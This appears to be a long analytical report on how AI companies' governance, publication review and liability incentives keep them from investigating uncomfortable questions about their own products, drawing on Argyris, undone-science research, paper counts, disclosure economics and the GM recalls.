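# Questions AI developers struggle to ask about themselves, and how outsiders can raise them

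## What makes a question hard for a company to ask about itself

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Each of these companies employs a safety team to find and reduce the risks of its own models. Outsiders depend heavily on what these teams find, because the companies hold the unreleased models, the records of how people use the released ones and many of the test results.

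Some questions are awkward for an internal team because the answer might be that the company should stop development, give up a product or change its leaders. A question is structurally hard when the way the company is organised gives staff little chance of reaching an honest answer, however honest they are themselves. It is unclear how many questions fit that description. AI companies do ask themselves some uncomfortable questions and publish the answers, so it takes evidence to show that a particular question is structurally hard.

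### What a safety team does and who can overrule it

Much of the work is testing. Staff check whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they look for signs that it deceives people. They also test their own safeguards by attacking them (red-teaming). Other work includes building the filters and monitoring that block misuse.

The questions a company asks about itself come largely from its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first one in 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Companies then report the results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is the company's written argument about how much danger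 its current models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

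OpenAI is even more explicit about who is in charge. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered launch and makes recommendations. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes all final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

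In both companies, safety staff advise and the chief executive decides, under a board that can step in if it learns enough to want to. Most firms work this way, and someone accountable has to decide. But an inquiry the chief executive would rather avoid needs strong support to go ahead.

### The four requirements

To examine a hard question about itself, a company needs a mandate to ask it, access to the data that would answer it, protection from penalty for the people asking, and a way to reach someone who can act. Lacking any one of these can be enough to make the effort fail.

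Suppose someone on a safety team suspects that a popular chatbot leaves some lonely users worse off after months of conversation, and wants to know whether the company should withdraw it.

It may be no one's job to ask whether a chatbot that slowly harms lonely people should be withdrawn. OpenAI reserves its framework for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and slow harm to lonely people fits those criteria poorly. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse, though since May 2026 a separate document on the company's legal duties has covered harmful manipulation. Anthropic also confines its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects. The employee would probably find a colleague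 who worked on the chatbot's behaviour more easily than one with authority to consider withdrawing it. OpenAI says its advisory group can recommend a proposed deployment, ask for more evaluation, or recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards. It also tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe harm, and few recommendations would be more disruptive than withdrawal.

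Once the employee has a mandate, they need months of conversation records, some measure of how users are faring, and a comparison group. OpenAI lets staff request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Both policies allow real internal scrutiny, but a report on weapons and sabotage contains little about loneliness, and the employee would need the cooperation of whoever controls the product's data.

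Staff who raise concerns have some formal protection. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, commits to protecting the people who make them from retaliation, and promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI has a similar channel for reporting breaches of its framework or problems in carrying it out. But a chatbot can comply fully with a safety framework and still do harm, which leaves staff with no breach to report. A rule against retaliation can also do little for an employee who is quietly passed over for promotion after raising a concern.

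Finally, the finding has to reach the people who can act on it. If the employee's manager softens it, or the advisory group turns it into a request for better safeguards, the chief executive may never have to consider withdrawal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it would need to hear about the issue first.

### Unasked, biased or withheld

When critics complain that a company "ignored" a risk, they may mean that nobody at the company asked about it. They may also mean that somebody asked but reached a biased answer, for instance by choosing an easy test or by deciding what counts as harm after seeing the results. Or they may mean that the company got a sound answer and didn't share it.

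These situations call for different remedies. A disinterested analyst with the same data can correct a biased answer. A court order can extract a document that a company has withheld, but not a study that nobody did. The three are hard to tell apart from outside. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a developer "softened or withheld" negative findings. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, reports worries that researchers at the big AI companies may be biased towards their employer's success, and that contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. These are the opinions of a small, hand-picked group, and they predate the non-disparagement promises now in Anthropic's policy.

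Redactions are the easiest form of withholding to spot. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction in the public version of a risk report and to trying to give a brief reason for it. Readers get no comparable notice of questions a company never began to investigate.

### Three test questions

These arrangements come under the most strain when a company has to ask whether to pause development, whether to withdraw a product, or whether its leadership is wrong. Each question threatens the people who would have to commission the inquiry, though in different ways.

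A pause in development would halt the work that the chief executive and board raise money and hire staff to do. Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now declines to promise that unilaterally, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and stresses in its log of changes to the policy that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). The argument against a unilateral promise could well be correct, but the executives who judge it also have the most to lose if it is wrong.

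A company loses revenue when it withdraws a product, and even investigating one is risky because a written finding of harm can come up later in a lawsuit. Executives therefore have some reason to prefer not knowing whether a product is harmful.

An inquiry into leadership error is the most circular kind, because the leaders who would normally commission it are also its subject. Anthropic's policy says that at least one board member will receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, but that clause does not mention the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive's office picks the safety advisers. That leaves the directors to investigate, and they may have to examine their own choice of chief executive using information supplied by the chief executive's staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's directors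 at least have a clear duty, since agreements with two state attorneys general require them to consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security.

### Argyris on undiscussable topics

Money and power explain a lot of this, but people also avoid subjects they could raise at little risk to themselves. Chris Argyris, who taught organisational behaviour at Harvard, studied this problem for decades. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, defines a defensive routine as any action, policy or procedure that spares people embarrassment or threat while keeping them from discovering the causes of either. His standard example is the mixed message, as when a manager tells someone to run a department but check with Joe on the tough decisions. The manager acts as if the instruction were consistent, makes the contradiction undiscussable, and then makes the undiscussability undiscussable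 too. That last step keeps the arrangement stable, because staff cannot even complain that the topic is off limits. Argyris thought whistleblowers were often caught between raising one problem that would expose many others and living with a cover-up.

Argyris's main evidence is a seminar exercise described in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (1982). Fifteen senior officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation read what a manager, Y, had said to an underperforming colleague, X. They judged Y blunt, controlling and insensitive, then wrote out how they would tell him so. Five were blunt themselves. The other ten "eased in" with leading questions meant to steer Y to a conclusion they had already reached but were hiding. When Argyris pointed out the inconsistency, one officer replied, smiling, that they were "too smart to say what we think". Argyris reports the same result from 27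 groups and slightly under 1,000 people.

He also describes a case outside the seminar room, in which managers at several levels of one organisation "rounded out" sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting top management too much while still covering themselves. This led to a multimillion-dollar error and the closure of major facilities, which lower-level managers had seen coming years earlier. The question had barely come up at the top, though people lower down already had the answer.

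Argyris also explains why a company can be both diligent and evasive. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) compares ordinary error correction, which he calls single-loop learning, to a thermostat that holds a room at 68 degrees. Double-loop learning would also involve questioning whether 68 is the right setting, and he found organisations much worse at that. Anthropic's safety policy includes a good deal of single-loop learning. Roughly once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, which explicitly does not cover whether the outcomes were sound. In 2024 it reported its own lapses, including a round of tests completed three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Many firms would skip such honest self-examination. One of Anthropic's responses was to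 lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company was sensibly questioning the interval or relaxing a rule it had failed to meet.

Argyris's evidence is open to question because he interpreted the scenarios himself. He also told readers that if his theory was correct, they could not write a dialogue that contradicted it, which makes the theory hard to refute. Toegel and Barsoux (2019), in *It's Time to Tackle Your Team's Undiscussables*, argue that the usual notion of an undiscussable is too simple. They distinguish four types, and the engineers at the blood-testing company Theranos who knew the device did not work but could not say so are an example of only one. OpenAI's request for advice that is protective yet non-disruptive also differs from Argyris's mixed messages because OpenAI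 published it, so anyone can discuss it.

He writes that organisations do correct some threatening errors, when hiding the error has become more threatening than fixing it. Outside pressure can make hiding an error the greater threat without changing anybody's character.

### How anyone can tell that a question went unasked

A question that nobody asked leaves no record, so the evidence is always indirect. Leaks are the most vivid source. Argyris cites the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that reached the newspapers in 1971, as showing how senior officials left underlying issues unsolved. But a leaked study usually shows that somebody did ask and that the organization kept the answer to itself. Witnesses can testify that a subject never came up, though faulty memory or old grudges may distort their accounts. Researchers can count a company's publications by topic, which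 reveals gaps without waiting for a disaster, but a count cannot distinguish unreleased work from work that nobody did. Accident inquiries, such as the one into the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, can reconstruct who said what in which meeting, but they begin only after something has gone badly wrong.

Studying only disasters can make silence look more dangerous than it is. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations each face a serious technical doubt, and staff keep quiet in 300 of them. Three of those 300 suffer a disaster, as does one of the other 700. Investigators study the four disasters and find silence in three, so readers conclude that silence leads to disaster. Silence does raise the risk sevenfold, from about 0.14% to 1%, but 297 of the 300 silent organisations avoided disaster and had no report written about them.

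If nearly every group Argyris tested softened bad news, then finding softened bad news inside a failed company does little to explain why that company failed when others did not. A fair test would compare the failed company with companies that faced similar doubts and survived, but material on those is scarce.

The same bias also hides cases, because inquiries follow explosions and crashes, where the harm is sudden and the victims are easy to count. If the chatbot in the earlier example did leave a small fraction of its users lonelier each month, no single event would prompt an inquiry, and the company's silence about it might never be counted as a failure.

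## What company safety teams study and what they leave out

Before an AI company publishes a finding about one of its products, the topic has to be part of some team's job, and the team needs staff, computing power and permission to use the data. Reviewers then decide whether the paper can be published. Any of these steps can keep a topic from being studied or published, even if no one has forbidden it.

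### How a topic gets dropped

A reorganisation can leave no team responsible for a question. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, where he had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team, splitting up its staff and moving its economic research group under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under one executive. Safety staff may now hear sooner what the researchers are building, but the person who sets their priorities is also responsible for research progress.

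Work on a topic can also decline because the people doing it leave. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of some 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI safety remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit.

Researchers who stay at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which cites ten current and former employees. People close to the company said executives often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to validate their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing. Many of the complaints concerned image and video models or new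 ways for AI to learn, so they are weak evidence of any bias against safety work. They do suggest that researchers may need approval from the same executives their questions would embarrass.

The same article describes how Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, left the company. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She joined Anthropic in January 2026.

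Research on users also needs data about them. Privacy is a good reason for a company to refuse, but it can also be a convenient excuse. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that technology products record how people use them, so companies can come across evidence of harm during normal operations. Companies can also choose not to collect such evidence. Meta staff allege that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect data on children using virtual reality.

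Even when researchers have the data, they can steer the answer by how they design the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards that Meta researchers used for good and bad effects. In one study of benefits to well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no effect.) In research on the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners applied a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so they did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the looser standard. Correcting for the number of outcomes is good practice, so the complaint is that Meta did not apply the same standard to the benefits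 it reported.

The last step is publication review. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that by April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months and requiring several approvals. That article summarises a Financial Times investigation, whose sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse. They said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a wish to avoid embarrassment alone does not easily explain.

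In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics", asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases Google had asked authors to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. Because the consultation came before the research, the review could affect which studies people started as well as what they published. That month Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, left after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her for refusing to retract it, but Google said she had resigned.

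Brundage left OpenAI because he wanted to work on issues that affect the whole industry, as he now does with outside auditing, and to publish more freely. In his farewell post he accepted that a company would place some limits on publication, but said OpenAI's had become too much for him. He also thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for areas of research that remain unfunded, incomplete or ignored although campaigners or other civil society groups think they deserve study (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, *Undone Science*, 2010). Research is expensive, and elites set the agenda for both public and private funding, so the knowledge produced tends to reflect their interests. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency, since funding comes from many sources and elites disagree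 with one another.

In one of their cases, government and industry assessed chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes one at a time and restricted those they could prove harmful. Greenpeace and a US-Canadian advisory commission argued that there were far too many of these chemicals to keep up with this way, and wanted regulators to presume the whole class dangerous. The extensive research on individual chemicals didn't address the critics' question about the class. Testing AI models before release has a similar limitation, because staff can examine each new model thoroughly and still learn nothing about how years of daily use affect people.

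Another of their studies is about fear. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they considered off limits. Formal rules set some of the limits, but more often the researchers had learned an unwritten one when someone rebuked them or a colleague, and the story then served as a warning to others. Much of the pressure came from activists rather than industry. One scientist worked only with mice and fruit flies to avoid the attention of animal rights groups, and some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation. Kempner chose her interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so the study doesn't show how common they are. But it does suggest that outsiders can also keep researchers from pursuing a question.

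### Counting the papers

One way to look for undone science in AI is to count what companies publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search of titles and abstracts, followed by a check with an OpenAI language model, left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

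A language model then read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend
- risks after release, including addictive or manipulative traits
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents, which act with some autonomy
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

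Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. A company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half a paper.

Companies concentrated their research on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Universities had come to do most of the work on ethics and bias, and companies gave consistently low priority to policy and to risks after release. Still, safety as a whole made up a larger share of generative AI papers at companies (16%) than at universities (12%). Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences what other researchers study.

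Strauss and colleagues searched separately for papers on eight areas in which AI products might do harm once people are using them. After the authorship adjustment, they found 67 company papers (about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers) and 217 university papers (about 6% of the universities'). The table shows their counts, with rates calculated from their adjusted totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

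| Area | Company papers | University papers | Company rate per 1,000 | University rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addictiveness) | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Commercial uses such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
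| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The companies compare better with universities on rates than on raw counts. They lag well behind on medicine and misinformation, but proportionally they publish twice as much on accuracy, probably because paying customers notice errors. The two groups hardly differ on behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' gaps to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts existential risk first. Commercial incentives alone cannot explain a gap that universities share, since universities have no chatbot to sell. Universities may lack the data.

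An earlier count found a similar concentration. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Four topics accounted for 69 of them: improving the human feedback used in training (31); interpretability, or working out what goes on inside a model (19); robustness in unusual situations (10); and safety evaluations (9). Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study them. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting or about containing a model its developers do not trust.

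Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic could benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Companies have good reason to study human feedback because it also makes chatbots more helpful. They have little reason to study model organisms, which could alarm the public, encourage regulation and help a court find a company negligent by proving that it knew of a danger. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to remain unattractive to companies in general, but thought Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered it, might continue. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, so incentives evidently don't determine on their own what a company will study.

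### What the counts miss

Companies have good reasons not to publish some safety research. Delaney and colleagues mention that details of a safeguard can help attackers, that publishing a method that makes models safer may help a rival if it also makes them more capable, and that writing papers takes time. Strauss and colleagues find that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, but its scientists may have done less research or just released less of it.

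The counts also miss some work that companies did publish. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. Delaney and colleagues corrected an early version of their paper after faulty code excluded relevant work. Even after that correction, Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output in the branch of interpretability he knew.

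Keyword searches can also miss relevant work. The behaviour search looked for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so it could miss a study of "emotional well-being". OpenAI ran such a study with researchers from MIT. According to an account carried by MIT Media Lab, the idea came in 2024, after outside testers of a new voice feature had begun thanking the chatbot and telling it "I'll miss you". The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. OpenAI could therefore study attachment when it chose to, but ChatGPT had been public for about a year and a half before the voice feature prompted the company's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being.

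### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Outsiders can learn little about unpublished work from the counts, so former employees' accounts matter more. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings on AI and the economy. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

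Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was releasing the technology as well as studying it, the company should build solutions and not only raise problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economists did rigorous work that covered possible disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. However, Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane's department handles lobbying, which the economists' findings could make harder.

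More detailed allegations followed in 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, discusses a New York Times article in which Jasmine Sun cited several anonymous sources. They told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the urban-rural gap in its use
- the way ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- the long-run economic outlook

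Lehane told Sun that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That might be a fair objection to long-run forecasts, which Saunders accepts are premature for such a young technology. It is a weaker objection to counting who uses ChatGPT, because that is applied research.

Sun's sources also described a rule against releasing anything about a problem until the company had a solution. This goes further than Kwon's memo, and OpenAI has not published any such policy. But even a mild preference for problems with solutions would most discourage publication on the questions central to this report. If the only remedy for a harm is to withdraw the product, the company may never have a solution it wants to announce, and it could withhold the finding indefinitely.

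It is unclear how far each of the five studies got. Saunders thinks OpenAI produced economic forecasts and kept them, but started the gender study and then dropped it.

### Do companies just study what only they can?

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Companies have the largest models and the most computing power, so perhaps they concentrate on work that nobody else can do and leave the rest to universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts industry's share of notable new AI models in 2024 at 90% and argues that universities should take up questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders.

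That division of labour explains why companies test unreleased models, which outsiders can't do without a company's help. It explains their interpretability research less well. Delaney and colleagues note that academics are well placed to improve interpretability methods because the work does not require the largest models, yet interpretability was the companies' second most common topic. It also doesn't explain the shortage of research on products already in use. Only the companies have the conversation logs, incident reports and internal performance data, so if they specialised in what only they can study, they should have published a great deal about the effects of their products. Strauss and colleagues found little such research, and noted that even Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people using its app but not businesses that built Claude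 into their own products.

Safety staff could reasonably answer that they prioritise the worst outcomes. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, testing for that before release is more urgent than finding out whether the model flatters people. This is a serious defence of how a small team spends its time, but it works less well for a company that shelves a study of its users after paying for it.

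Competition does not fully explain such a decision either, because Anthropic faces the same competition and has published unflattering results. Saunders cites its research on users who regretted personal decisions they had handed to Claude, and an experiment in which junior engineers using its coding tool worked little faster and understood the work less well. Saunders adds that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand, and that the company is selective too, since an internal employee survey became public only through a leak. Publishing bad results may therefore harm Anthropic less than it would harm a rival with a different reputation.

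## Whether to withdraw a product: how liability discourages finding out

A company that shelves a study of its own product may be acting on sound legal advice. In 1973 Edward Ivey, a junior engineer at General Motors (GM), estimated in a memo that deaths in fuel-tank fires were costing the company $2.40 per car. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, and noted that nobody could really put a value on human life. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 called Ivey's documents some of the "potentially most harmful and most damaging" that GM could ever have to produce in court. GM argued for years that Ivey had been speaking only for himself, but it lost that defence in 1998, when lawyers in a Florida case obtained the in-house lawyer's comments. The following year a Los Angeles jury awarded six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in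 punitive damages. The total later fell to about $1.2 billion.

The cars would have been just as dangerous if Ivey had never made his calculation, but the plaintiffs would have had less evidence to show the jury. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents, so a company that studies a danger may be creating evidence for its opponents. Evidence that the company knew of the danger and carried on can also lead to punitive damages.

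### When a test is worth paying for

An invented example, much simpler than any real case, shows when a company is better off not knowing whether its product is harmful. The company makes a profit of π from a product that has probability p of being harmful. If the product is harmful, outsiders can prove it with probability q, in which case the company owes L in damages. A test that costs c would show for certain whether the product is harmful, and if it is, the company would withdraw it.

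If the company sells without testing, it expects to make π − pqL. If it tests, it keeps the profit only when the product turns out to be safe, so it expects (1 − p)π − c. Testing is the better choice only if

c < p(qL − π)

The table takes π = 100, p = 0.2 and L = 400.

| Chance that outsiders prove harm (q) | Expected return without a test | Expected return with a test, before paying for it | Most that a test is worth |
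|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

If outsiders can prove harm only a quarter of the time, no test is worth its price to the company, even though there is a one in five chance that the product is hurting people. A test costing 40 is worth buying if the company is certain to pay for any harm it does, but not if it has an even chance of avoiding payment.

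Companies have more reason to look for faults they can repair than for faults that would force them to withdraw the product. If a company could repair a harmful product for 20 and go on selling it, the 20 would replace π in the formula, and a test costing up to 16 would be worthwhile even at q = 0.25.

The formula also leaves out Ivey's problem, because it uses the same q whether or not the company tests. In practice, a bad result also helps customers who have already been hurt. Suppose a harmful product would leave the company facing another 400 in claims over past sales, and a damning test report would raise those customers' chance of proving their case from 0.5 to 0.75. The extra expected cost is 0.2 × 0.25 × 400 = 20, which cancels the test's entire value at q = 0.5. Testing is therefore cheapest before launch, when nobody has a claim yet.

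Real companies also have consciences, reputations and regulators to consider, and they run many tests that this formula would rule out.

### Would compulsory disclosure help?

Requiring companies to publish their test results, so that they cannot hide bad ones, can discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain why in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Consumers distrust silence, but they cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test, so hiding a bad result is still more profitable than admitting it. A firm that must publish whatever it learns cannot hide bad results, so it has less to gain from testing.

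As an invented example, suppose a firm earns 120 if it shows that its product is safe and 40 if consumers learn that it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. Under compulsory disclosure, consumers know that a silent firm is not hiding a bad result, and an untested product earns 70. Testing raises the expected return to 80, so the firm will pay up to 10 for it. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm may be hiding a bad result, so silence earns only 60. A firm that tests earns 120 half the time and stays silent and earns 60 the other half, an average of 90, so it will pay up to 30 for testing.

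Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can leave society better off, and they found no simple condition for telling which will. In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms test their products, find them safe and announce it. Firms that discover a danger say nothing and keep selling, so the extra tests do little to help someone who wants to know which products to withdraw.

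The result changes under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Consumers who are sure of compensation don't need to know about the danger, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm has its own reason to investigate, because it needs to know what to charge. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms in the model take just enough care to avoid paying, so the original problem returns.

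Conclusions differ across economic models. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concluded that sellers spend too much on gathering information when they can choose what to reveal, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure works best when buyer and seller start equally informed, but can work less well when the seller already knows more. An AI company that has watched people use its model for months already knows more than its customers.

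Heavier penalties may not solve the problem either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about.

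Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as report the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if regulators knew exactly which tests to require, but doubt that they do. For example, US rules make mattress manufacturers test how a mattress stands up to a flame for 30 minutes, but not how poisonous the smoke is.

### Wagner on choosing ignorance

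Strict liability encourages testing only if injured people can prove what injured them, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner thinks they often can't. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she criticises several scholars for overlooking this, including Shavell, who argued in 1992 that strict liability would lead firms to gather the right amount of information. Shavell's argument holds only if injured people can almost always prove the cause, but by Wagner's account they almost never can for many chemicals.

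A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to show the court research linking that chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research, and if it does none, probably nobody will. Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer, such as how closely people resemble laboratory animals in their response to a chemical, from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Courts count the missing evidence against the victim in both cases.

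Manufacturers that do test their products get no dependable reward. Some courts excuse a company whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses the court. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses this protection and any bad results count against it. Regulators also discourage testing when they respond to a worrying study by demanding more tests or restricting sales, since a company with nothing to report is likely to escape their attention.

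Wagner's evidence is the shortage of research. More than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. Citing a 1984 US National Research Council review, she reports that the data allowed at least a partial assessment of health hazards for 94% of pesticides, 92% of drugs and 95% of food additives, all of which were subject to testing requirements, but for only about 10% of largely unregulated chemicals. These numbers are old, but they are good evidence that companies test when they have to. They are weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits deters voluntary testing, since companies might skip it anyway because it costs money and seldom increases sales. Wagner holds the courts only partly responsible for the shortage.

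She would make manufacturers responsible for basic testing instead of leaving it to the people who sue them. She also limits her claim to harms that take a long time to appear, since a victim can more easily prove an immediate injury or a rare disease with a single known cause. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) returns to the subject and describes how corporations avoid liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need, as tobacco companies' lawyers once did.

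### General Motors and the ignition switch

GM took about a decade to act on a fatal fault, even though crashes are sudden and leave a wreck to examine, which should give a carmaker less to gain from ignorance than a chemical company.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine, cut the power steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM began a recall in February 2014 that grew to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. Insurance Journal (2014) reported at least 13 linked deaths at the time of GM's internal report that June. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, later accepted 124 death claims.

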